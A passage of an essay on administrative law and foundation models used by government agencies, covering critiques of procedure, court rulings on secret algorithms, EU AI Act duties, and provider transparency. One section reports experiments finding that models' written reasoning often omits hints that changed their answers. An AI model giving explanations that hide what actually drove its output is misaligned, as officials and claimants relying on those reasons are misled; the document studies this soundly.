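Kingsbury later suggested that where no strong legal authority exists, the participants can decide what they will recognise as law. His theory would apply more easily if many governments refused to buy from providers that did not consult, and providers came to regard consultation as an obligation. The government deals announced so far show little sign of this.

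Critics make a related charge of managerialism. They say that global administrative law is management described in legal language, and that it degrades legal terms by using them where managers remain in control. AI companies invite the same suspicion. Schramm finds Anthropic's phrase "constitutional AI" a questionable name for what he considers ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the behaviour its developers want. Yet he regards such borrowing from public law as a significant experiment.

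Kingsbury doubts that theory can settle the charge, because the charge is partly about facts. The legal language has had some effect if a company's lawyers can stop a release for breaking the company's published rules, but the critics are right about any company whose managers can waive those rules when a deadline approaches.

### Could procedure make unjust power look fair?

Procedure might also do harm even when it works as intended. Writing from the perspective of developing countries, Chimni (2005) argues in *Cooption and Resistance* that without reform of the substantive rules, global administrative law can do little for justice and may legitimise unjust laws and institutions. He also rejects a strict separation between procedure and substance, since substantive rules can co-opt and subvert procedure. Suppose a provider's contract lets it retire any version whenever it chooses. Consulting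 host states on the retirement date would make their loss more orderly but leave in place the clause that puts them in a weak position.

He nevertheless thinks procedure can be a tool of resistance, as administrative law has been for social movements, and in a 2017 book he included adherence to global administrative law in his programme for reforming international institutions.

Another worry is that people adopt the procedures without the political ideals that once justified them. Administrative procedure developed alongside self-government, and a hearing means less when the people it serves have no part in choosing who holds it. In *Rule of Law and Participation*, Mendes (2013) connects participation in international rulemaking with the rule of law and analyses that rulemaking as part of composite procedures. The same approach would suit AI in public services, where a claimant's treatment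 can depend on the provider's rules, the integrator's settings and the agency's decision together. If each body examines only its own part, the combined result may go unexamined.

Zalnieriute, in *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, goes further and accuses companies and governments of deliberately using procedure to steer the public away from how much power these companies should have and towards safeguards on how they use it. She calls this "procedural fetishism". Procedure looks politically neutral, so a government can appear to regulate without prohibiting anything. Her examples include Meta's Oversight Board and American privacy rules that let companies avoid liability by posting their data practices in a privacy policy.

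Zalnieriute and Abiri draw opposite lessons from the same psychological research on procedural justice. It found that people judge fairness largely by how an authority reached its decision, and that they accept even unfavourable decisions more readily after an explanation they can follow. Abiri concludes that AI governance needs public authorship, understandable reasons and real opportunities for challenge, because accuracy alone will not persuade people that power is rightful. Zalnieriute concludes that companies can use procedure to win acceptance they do not deserve.

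The research supports both conclusions, so acceptance can't be the measure of success. A claimant might leave a polite, well-explained hearing content with a wrong refusal. Abiri thinks corporate procedure can reduce arbitrariness but cannot supply public authority. His argument draws heavily on social media, where companies deal with users directly. In a public service, an agency with its own legal authority stands between the company and the user, so the deficit he describes is smaller, though it remains for choices the agency cannot control.

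Zalnieriute's strongest evidence is about data protection. Citing the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman, she describes how compliance staff, auditors and engineers turned privacy law into checklists and training, which courts and regulators then accepted as proof of compliance. She reports that none of 26 recent studies of the European Union's data protection regulation and American privacy laws found any meaningful effect on people's privacy. But these laws were binding and companies still weakened them in practice, so the same could happen to some of the substantive obligations she prefers.

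She proposes several of these at once:

- an international treaty that binds AI companies directly, beginning with data privacy
- outright bans on some uses, such as the moratoriums on facial recognition in American cities
- breaking up and taxing the largest companies
- running AI as a public utility
- laws that acknowledge the minerals and low-paid labour that poorer countries contribute to AI

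For host states, the important difference between a ban and a breakup is who could carry it out. A host state can ban a use within its borders immediately, while breaking up an American company is mainly up to American authorities. For an entitlement system, a ban may be the better answer.

A treaty needs the agreement of many states, and developing countries' efforts in the 1970s to control multinational companies through the United Nations had largely failed by the mid-1980s. Zalnieriute rejects the excuse that international law cannot bind companies. Hugo Grotius, often called the father of modern international law, was counsel to the Dutch East India Company and argued that the law of nations put public bodies and private companies in the same category. His argument shows that the law can accommodate companies, but he was claiming a right for his client to wage war, and companies have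 been less willing to accept duties.

Substantive rules still need procedures. If a country banned AI systems that decide benefit claims, someone would have to determine whether the ban covers a system that only recommends a decision, and the agency or a claimant would want to challenge the answer. Zalnieriute accepts that safeguards help make automated decisions accurate and consistent, but she objects to treating them as sufficient.

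Kingsbury concedes much of this. He accepts that global administrative law is likely to benefit those who already have power or money, as critics of participation also argue, and that it may do more to legitimise injustice than to reduce it. He still defends it as a way to criticise existing arrangements and demand changes, and he doubts that it displaces any more promising strategy.

That defence is weakest if a government accepts a company's voluntary review panel instead of a statute, the outcome Zalnieriute fears, and strongest where no statute is likely, as in a small host state with little influence over the company.

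### The public utility alternative

A public utility supplies an essential service, such as water or electricity, under legal duties that usually include serving everyone on fair terms. The legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman wants to revive the idea for other private powers through "firewalls, public obligations, and public options". Roughly, these would separate the essential service from its owner's other interests, impose duties towards the public, and create publicly provided alternatives. This approach is attractive because a statute would create the duties, so nobody would have to argue about whether they were law. Utility regulators also commonly hold hearings and publish reasons, so the approach would bring back administrative procedure and make it legally binding.

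Schramm thinks Rahman's proposals belong in any full solution but would do more for access than for design. A provider keeps changing what its model does, whereas water stays much the same from year to year. Utility law also tends to apply only within a country's borders. A host state could impose duties on a provider's service within its territory, but the provider might leave a small market rather than comply.

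Cohen's *Public Utility for What?* adds that governance efforts have concentrated on models and their uses, although some of the most persistent faults involve the data. She argues that the dominant providers' huge datasets are themselves becoming infrastructure. Schramm quotes her earlier criticism that the utility approach is "relatively insensitive" to how infrastructure is configured and where its inputs come from, and that it handles redesign badly. For example, a law that guaranteed Albania access to a model at a fair price would give Albania no say over how much Albanian law the provider included in the training data.

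Public ownership would answer more of Zalnieriute's criticism, because the owner would choose the data and the design. She includes it among the possible forms of a utility, at any level from a city to a group of countries. A small country would probably need partners to afford it. Public ownership would also give governments control of the model, and some of them would like their assistants to repeat official positions.

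### A test for any procedure

Zalnieriute and Kingsbury disagree about whether procedures change decisions, which observers can check at least in part. Published reports, comments and hearings are not enough to pass this test, since a company can produce all of them and still do what it had planned. A procedure passes if it led the body to decide differently in a way that mattered to the people affected. It matters more if the body also changed the rule for others in the same position.

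It can be hard to establish what caused a decision to change. Zalnieriute recounts how Google set up an external council to help implement its AI principles, refused to reveal how it had selected a controversial member, and then abandoned the council. Protest by Google's own employees led to that reversal. An effect can also be missed. A review panel that rarely overturns anything may be useless, or it may have made officials more careful beforehand. Comparing drafts with final rules, or decisions from before and after the panel existed, can help to distinguish the two.

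A procedure would have helped the woman in country B if the provider had delayed the update until agencies had tested it, or if someone had found the wrong answer and told her she could still apply.

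## How far does a country's own administrative law reach when the model belongs to a foreign company?

A court can often help someone like the man who claimed a disability benefit without deciding the provider's legal status, because the agency remains responsible for its own decisions. Suppose his agency uses a foreign company's model to summarise medical files, and the summary of his file leaves out a specialist's letter. He can appeal against the refusal just as he could before the agency used the model. The agency has to show that it considered the evidence, and it can't blame the model any more than it could blame a careless clerk.

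Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) explain in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that in English law, the official whom the law names as decision-maker may take advice but may not hand the whole decision to someone else. The official must also consider all relevant information and ignore anything irrelevant. These rules concern how the official decided, so a judge can apply them without knowing how a model works. In the man's case, the judge needs only the letter, the summary and the refusal.

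Judicial review usually does not extend to the provider. In the 1987 Datafin case, English courts accepted that they could review a private panel that policed company takeovers, although no statute had given it any power. But they have generally refused to review bodies whose power comes only from contract, and a provider's power over an agency mostly comes from contract.

Getting to court is also hard. In *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*, Tomlinson and McGurk report that very few British disputes over government AI have reached a full judgment, although a public register lists more than a hundred tools. In one rare case, about a rule-based system, the department involved warned that losing could disrupt a significant part of its operating model. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has begun to consider legislation, but its work will probably take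 several years.

### Courts and secret systems

A few courts have dealt with suppliers who kept their methods secret. The school district in Houston, Texas, scored teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved, and used the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. The software company SAS calculated the scores using a method it treated as a trade secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, and allowed their due process claim against the district to go to trial. He rejected their other constitutional claims.

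The judge did not order SAS to reveal its method. He wrote that if a policy built on secret algorithms denied people due process, the remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not independently verify, so SAS lost one use for its product. The case also exposed a difficulty with shared systems, because correcting one teacher's score meant rerunning the analysis, which could change everyone else's.

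In Britain, South Wales Police scanned crowds with facial recognition software from the Japanese company NEC. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this, and the Court of Appeal ruled for him in 2020. It found that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate, and that the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. NEC had declined, for commercial reasons, to disclose its training data. The judges thought this understandable but held that it did not excuse the police, who could not delegate their equality duty.

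The ruling did not bind NEC or find its software biased, but it gave the police a reason to have the software tested from outside, which needs no access to training data. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published tests that the force and London's Metropolitan Police had commissioned. An agency could have a foundation model tested the same way, on cases drawn from its own benefit rules.

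Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, went further in 2019. Teachers had complained that a ministry algorithm assigned them to posts, sometimes far from home, without regard to their preferences. In April the judges held that the algorithm was an administrative rule in mathematical form, so it had to be fully knowable and open to full review by a court. In December they added that software companies could not rely on confidentiality, because a company that puts its tool at the service of public authority accepts the transparency this requires. The defendant was still the ministry, though. And a ministry can write out its rule for matching teachers to posts, whereas a teacher would learn nothing from the billions of published parameters of a foundation model.

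Other courts and officials have given secrecy more weight. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and intellectual property law protected it. Comparing legal systems in *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards*, della Cananea finds that they share principles such as due process and human supervision, but differ markedly where intellectual property and "black box" systems limit access.

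A court can also strike down a whole scheme. The Dutch system SyRI combined data from government databases to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil liberties groups, a trade union and two writers sued the state, which would not disclose the risk model or its indicators. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough, and declared the legislation non-binding. The claimants did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged any particular person. The state ran SyRI itself, so the judgment had no direct effect on a commercial supplier.

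### SCHUFA: when a supplier's score is the decision

The courts in the cases above dealt only with the public body, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) imposed duties on a supplier in a dispute about a loan. A lender in Germany had turned a woman down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics. When she asked what information it held on her, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

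The legal question concerned Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA argued, in effect, that it had made no decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The scoring was fully automated, and the referring German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays such a determining role.

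The judges were trying to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank generally did not have the information to give her one. The data protection lawyer Ruth Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling puts the Article 22 duties on the credit agency as well as the lender.

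Scoring of this kind is unlawful unless a contract with the person makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. Those safeguards must let the person put their case, have a human intervene and contest the result. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law met these conditions. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

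### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: an explanation against a trade secret

The second dispute began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her as too great a risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the assessment. The firm objected that this would reveal a trade secret, and lost in court in 2019. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the firm had already told her enough, although the firm had given her no new information.

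She went back to court. The judge noticed that the information the firm had given her suggested very good credit, while in the assessment it had actually used, the firm had judged that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The judge asked the CJEU what information the firm had to give her.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, because she needs it to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. It also held that a system's complexity does not excuse a firm from explaining it.

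On trade secrets, the CJEU required the firm to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the interests on both sides and decide how much the woman could see. Austrian law generally excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR. The CJEU's solution protects the firm's secrets without letting the firm decide what counts as one. However, the process is slow, and the CJEU ruled more than five years after the woman had first won.

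### Could the SCHUFA reasoning reach a model provider?

An agency and a provider divide knowledge much as the bank and SCHUFA did. The agency generally cannot explain how the model weighed a claimant's file, and the provider, which knows more about the model, can say that it made no decision. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* (2023) reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared AI systems to credit agencies on the day of the judgment, noting that both often do the preparatory work for a decision.

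A benefits agency might use a model to read each claim file and recommend an award or a refusal. If officials follow nearly every recommendation, a court could treat the recommendation as the decision, even though an official signs it. The agency would then need a law that authorises automated decisions and provides safeguards. To make this argument, a claimant would need figures on how often officials overrule the model. An agency that had never kept those figures would struggle to rebut the argument.

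This argument makes the agency responsible, though, and probably not the provider. Article 22 of the GDPR places its duties on the "controller", whoever determines why and how personal data is processed. SCHUFA chose the factors and weights, kept its own records on people and sold the resulting scores. When a benefits agency builds on a foundation model, the agency supplies the file, writes the instructions and asks for the recommendation, and the provider normally processes the data on the agency's behalf. The provider's training choices affect how the model processes every file, but the provider does not assess individual claimants for its own purposes.

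A provider or integrator would look more like SCHUFA if it sold a finished assessment service that scored applicants by criteria it had chosen and drew on data it held. Otherwise, a claimant could ask the CJEU to read "controller" as broadly as it read "decision", for the same purpose of closing the gap. The provider could reasonably reply that a bank could not recalculate a SCHUFA score, whereas an agency can run a claimant's file through the model again with a different income and see whether the recommendation changes.

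The woman in country B would gain less, even if her country is in the EU. SCHUFA's score harmed people because banks acted on it, but no official acted on the assistant's answer to her.

### What the AI Act requires of the agency

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to providers wherever they have their headquarters (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But a claimant is most likely to rely on the duties of the "deployer", the organisation using the AI system, which here is the agency. The Act's strictest requirements cover "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services (Annex III). A tool that only prepares material for an assessment may not count as high-risk, unless it profiles people. An assistant that explains the rules to the public is probably not high-risk.

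Article 26 requires deployers of a high-risk system to follow its instructions, assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes or assists a decision about them. Deployers who have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform its supplier and the regulator and suspend its use.

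Article 27 requires public bodies, among others, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. The assessment must cover who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how humans will oversee the system and how people can complain. The agency must send the results to the regulator and update the assessment if it considers that any of this has changed. An agency that does not notice what a new model version has changed may therefore never revise its assessment.

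Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* quotes the provision, which entitles the person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An official's involvement does not remove the right, although it can under the GDPR. But the claim is against the agency, not the model's provider, and the European Commission's *Article 86* adds that the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

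In July 2026 the EU postponed much of this. The reasons given in the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, hosts a text with all the amended dates, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Provision | Original date | Date after the amendment | Public-sector systems already in use by then |
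|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26 (use and oversight) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |
| Article 27 (rights assessment) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |
| Article 86 (explanation) | 2 August 2026 | Not postponed | Unclear |

Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other two, and the amendment did not delay it. A law firm's note, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says that everything the amendment did not delay began to apply on 2 August 2026, so in principle a claimant can already use the right in Article 86.

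Article 86 may not yet apply in practice, for two reasons. The rules that define a high-risk system are among the postponed parts, so an agency could argue that no system yet has that status. The amended Act also says that "this Regulation", not merely the postponed chapter, applies to high-risk systems from before December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. Those that public authorities use have a final deadline of August 2030. Read literally, this would leave Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to for now. A court might reject that reading, since lawmakers expressly postponed other provisions but not Article 86. Until a court rules, claimants are safer relying on the GDPR and national law.

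### Can an agency give the model's reasons?

All of these rights assume that the agency knows why it reached its decision. Germany's federal statute on administrative procedure requires an authority to state the grounds that "moved" it to decide, as Huck (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Law*. He argues that an official who signs a machine's draft without reviewing it complies in form only, because the stated grounds did not move the official to decide. In his view, asking the model to explain its criteria does not solve the problem, because the answer at best describes a system and does not justify a decision in law.

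Experiments suggest that such answers can be poor descriptions too. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's choice, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. It did so in 25% of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

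In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models ordinary questions without planted hints: whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave plausible arguments each time. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini showed this pattern in 13% of cases, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

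The low figure is encouraging, but it measures only consistency, and a perfectly consistent model can still omit what influenced it. Suppose a caseworker once wrote "probably exaggerating" on the man's file. The model might follow that remark and then list only medical facts as its reasons, and nothing in the text would alert the official. Both experiments used models that providers have since replaced, and newer ones may do better or worse. An agency would need results for the version it runs, on files like its own.

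As with a model's explanation, an official's stated reasons may not be what drove the decision, and courts cannot read officials' minds. The law deals with this by treating the reasons as the authority's own and requiring it to defend them against the evidence. So an official who reads the file, tests the model's argument and adopts it has real reasons for the decision, however the model produced that argument. The problem arises when the official signs without checking, which is tempting if the agency bought the model to save time.

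Huck would go further and treat the instructions and settings that shape a model's output as part of the grounds for a decision. He considers their use unlawful if the agency can't translate them into a legal argument. That test would be hard for any foundation model to pass if it extended to the trained parameters, which nobody can translate in this way. He accepts that models can usefully prepare routine decisions, such as fees and simple grants, where the statute leaves little discretion. Since March 2026, 17 German municipalities have been piloting AI agents in areas that include citizenship and housing, but no statute specifies which prompts or model versions they must record.

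Records are the centre of the alternative that Cobbe and colleagues propose, which they call reviewability. They start from the observation that English courts mostly judge how an official reached a decision, and that English law imposes no general duty to give reasons. A court could review an automated process in the same way if the people responsible kept suitable records of each stage. The framework has twelve steps in four stages:

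- commissioning: defining the problem, assessing the impact, procurement
- model building: collecting data, preparing it, training, testing
- decision-making: deployment, use, consequences
- investigation: audit, disclosure

The paper advises against recording everything, since too much information can hide a problem just as too little can. It recommends records that suit whoever will judge the process, whether a regulator, a court or the agency's own managers.

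With a foundation model, the agency can keep most of these records itself, but the provider controls nearly all of the model's development. The agency can test the finished model on its own cases. It can't document how the provider selected the training data, and any right to find out would have to come from a contract or a regulator. This may matter little for the man's appeal, because the file, prompt, model version, summary and official's notes would show at which step the letter was lost.

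Good records would also make the CJEU's suggestion workable. The agency could change one fact in his claim at a time, run each variation several times because models can answer the same question differently, and tell him which facts changed the result. This shows how the model behaves without relying on the explanations it generates. The agency can do this only while it still has access to the model version that handled his claim, and the provider decides how long that version stays available.

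### Three courts and one model

An update made wrong answers more common in all three benefits assistants from the earlier example. If the woman in country B learns of the mistake, her country's law may help her. German social courts, for instance, recognise a claim that can put people in the position they would have been in had the authority advised them correctly. Under a rule like that, she could have her benefit backdated. But she would have to prove what the assistant told her, and the agency may have deleted the conversation to protect her privacy.

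Her judge would see one wrong answer. The assistant also gave wrong answers before the update, so nothing about her case would point to the new version as the cause. A broader challenge, like those of Bridges and the Dutch campaigners, could reveal more. A claimants' group in country A could ask the court to examine whether the agency tested the update against the country's benefit rules. If the agency had not, the court might suspend the assistant until the agency did, which would spare people in country A the extra errors.

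The judgment would bind the agency in country A. That agency could return to the old version, if the provider still offered it, or change supplier, but it could not make the provider correct the model. The court could not readily do so either, because the provider would not normally be a party to the case and may have no office or assets in the country against which to enforce an order. A judge might also hesitate to order a change that would alter answers in countries B and C, whose benefit rules are not at issue in the case.

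Suing the provider for compensation would also be difficult. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software. However, they compensate for harm such as injury and property damage, but not for purely financial loss such as a missed benefit.

That leaves commercial pressure. The provider might repair the model to keep the agency in country A as a customer, and every other customer on that version would benefit. It has more reason to do so for country C, the heaviest user, than for country B, the lightest. If the agency in country A changed supplier instead, the assistant in country B would keep making the extra errors, and officials there would learn of them only by reading a foreign judgment and recognising their own model version in it.

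## What would a provider have to disclose, and what do providers disclose now?

Officials in country B could tell that a foreign judgment concerned their own assistant only if they knew which model and version it ran and the court had named that version. Stating either fact takes one line. What else a provider or agency should disclose depends on who will read it and what that reader can do.

An agency can test an assistant, change its instructions or replace it. To do this well, it needs to know what the provider trained and tested the model on, how much worse the model does in the country's own language than in English, and when a new version is coming, early enough to try it out. It also needs to know about failures that other customers have found. A regulator checks whether the provider has met its legal duties, so it needs reports of serious incidents and the records behind the provider's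 claims, including some that the provider would not show a customer. It could also keep a list of which public services run on which model. A researcher needs enough detail to repeat the provider's tests, which means the prompts, the scoring code and access to the same version.

Service users need less information. The woman in country B needs to know that a model wrote the answer and where to check it, and she needs to hear from the agency if it later finds that many such answers were wrong. Facts about training data would not help her.

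### Article 53 of the EU AI Act

The EU has made part of this compulsory. Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models", the Act's term for foundation models. The duties began in August 2025, and fines for breaking them became possible a year later. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation up to date, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
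- give information to organisations that intend to build the model into AI systems of their own
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office

The file for regulators is the fullest, covering how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. *Annex XI* (2024) adds details such as the architecture and the number of parameters. National authorities in the EU can also request information through the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but a regulator in a host state outside the EU has no such right. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, though a rise in wrong benefit advice from 2% to 3% would probably not count as one.

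Organisations that build on the model get a shorter list of disclosures. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires providers to give them at least the model's intended tasks, usage policies, release date, architecture, input and output formats, licence and technical means of integration, plus the type and origin of the training and testing data. The list omits test results, weaknesses by language and incidents.

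The article's general wording is broader, requiring the information to give these organisations "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A ministry whose assistant misreads eligibility rules in Estonian could fairly call that a limitation. The provider could reply that the same sentence protects its trade secrets.

The Act also exempts developers of models under a free and open-source licence from giving documentation to regulators or integrators, unless it classes the models as posing "systemic risk". These developers must still publish the parameters, the architecture and information on usage. An agency that runs its own copy of such a model to avoid depending on a provider may therefore give up the right to ask how the developer tested it.

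### The transparency chapter of the Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, contains a single documentation commitment with three measures.

Signatories to the Code of Practice agree to document each model when they release it, update the documents for new versions, and keep the old documents until ten years after the release. They can use a standard form, which the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises as covering the model's properties, distribution, use, training process, data, computing and energy consumption. This form, the *Model Documentation Form*, marks who should receive each item. Integrators receive their items without asking,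 but the AI Office has to request its items and state the legal basis and purpose.

The second measure is the most useful one for an agency. Signatories must publish a contact address, and they must normally supply any further information an integrator needs to understand the model or comply with the Act within 14 days of a request. An agency in the EU that builds on a model through a cloud company could write directly to the provider, even though it may have no contract with it. The Code doesn't clearly oblige the provider to run a test it has never run, so an agency that asks how well the model reads Estonian benefit law might get a prompt reply that doesn't answer the question.

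Under the third measure, signatories protect the records from errors and tampering. The ten-year rule would help in a late appeal because the documents would still be available after the model version was gone. But nobody could rerun the man's disability file without the model version itself.

This leaves two gaps for the agency. Signatories must update the documentation when the model changes, but neither Article 53 nor this chapter sets a notice period before a change or retirement. The Code also only encourages signatories to consider publishing the documentation.

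### An agency that buys a finished assistant

The duty to inform covers organisations that integrate the model, so an agency's rights depend on how it got its assistant. The Act uses "provider" for both model developers and suppliers of finished AI systems. Its definition, in Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, includes a public authority that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. If a German benefits agency hires a contractor to build an assistant on an OpenAI model and launches it under the agency's name, the agency should therefore count as that system's provider and can ask OpenAI for the information.

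Estonian schools, by contrast, use a version of ChatGPT itself. OpenAI makes both the model and the product, and the schools don't integrate the model into anything, so this part of Article 53 gives them no right to information. If a different company sells the finished assistant, that company can get the information, but Article 53 does not require it to pass any on. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, also reads the duty as a way to help those who integrate the model do so safely.

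An agency might try to close the gap by putting its own name on a ready-made product. The definition requires that the agency had the system developed, so rebranding alone is probably not enough, though a substantial adaptation might be. A benefits advice assistant probably does not count as high-risk. If a product does, the agency should at least receive instructions once the postponed Article 26 obliges it to follow them.

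This gap in disclosure affects agencies that buy finished products, which are likely to be the ones without engineers who could find the missing information themselves.

| Reader | What Article 53 and the Code give | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Agency that builds its own assistant | The Annex XII information and answers to further questions | Routine test results by language, advance notice of changes, other customers' incidents |
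| Agency that buys a finished assistant | Only what is public | Any right to ask the provider |
| Regulator in the EU | Full documentation on request | A list of the public services on each model |
| Researcher | The public training summary | Test prompts, code and lasting access to old versions |
| Service user | The public training summary | Any warning that answers were wrong |

### What companies publish: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

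Because Article 53 makes so little public, outsiders still depend mostly on what companies volunteer. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other American universities have measured these disclosures since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), breaks transparency down into 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects.

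The team contacted 23 companies about their flagship models as of May 2025. Seven submitted reports, and the team used public documents to compile reports on six more. Two people separately scored every item and agreed on 89%. Each company could then dispute its scores or publish more information.

The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14. Among the providers whose models governments use in the services described earlier, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Microsoft, whose cloud Albania uses to access OpenAI's models, declined to take part.

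The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025, partly because the test became harder and the four companies added that year all scored below average. The team replaced 55 of the indicators, tightened others and kept only nine unchanged. But some companies also withdrew information. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing and energy it used for training, and in 2025 it did not. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower, Meta by 29 points and Mistral by 37.

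Companies are weakest on the properties of their training data, including its mix of languages, where they earned 15% of the available points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored nothing in this group of indicators, so an Albanian official would not have found out from them how much Albanian their models were trained on. The other companies' scores imply that at most two, IBM and perhaps Writer, disclosed the mix of languages.

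Providers disclose more about changes to their models. All 13 companies publish a change log and terms of use. But at least six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, publish no protocol for naming and retiring versions, which makes it harder for customers to be sure which version they are using.

Twelve companies publish tests of what their models can do, but only two release the code and prompts researchers would need to repeat them. Four publish the results of risk tests when they release a model. The companies also disclose little about where their models are used. On the seven indicators of a model's impact, which include disclosure of the five largest government contracts, OpenAI earned one point and Amazon none.

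Publishing transparency scores seems to have changed what companies disclose. In 2024 each company disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average, and in 2025 companies' exchanges with the researchers raised the average score by almost ten points. But a company that expects a bad score can stop taking part, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30% between the 2024 and 2025 editions, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

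Customers may have more influence. On average, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more because they take on the model's risks. Agencies take on those risks too, so they could demand as much. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

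Companies that had signed the Code of Practice scored about 11 points higher than the rest. This gap is weak evidence of the Code's effect, because the Code came out halfway through the scoring.

### Public registers of government AI

A provider might be unable to publish a list of the public services that use its model. IBM and Writer told the index team that they lack information about how customers use their models. Agencies know how they use the models, and some governments make them record this in a public register of AI systems.

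*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) draws on 8,368 records from national registers and international collections, covering 72 countries. It cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government, but only three had a compulsory register of uses and ten more had a voluntary one.

The two researchers reduced the registers' varied columns to 23 common fields. Every register gave the system's name and the organisation responsible, and most gave the type of technology, a description and whether the system was in use. Only the American register had a field for how people could appeal. Only the Dutch and American registers covered risks, only the French and Dutch covered the legal basis, and only the French and American covered outside evaluation.

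None of the 23 fields is for the underlying foundation model or its version. An entry may name a supplier in the fields for who developed the system and how the agency bought it, and an agency might mention the model in its description. Even then, the model's name can be too vague to identify the version. Privacy International could identify the model behind Britain's Consult as GPT-4o, but OpenAI released several dated versions under that name.

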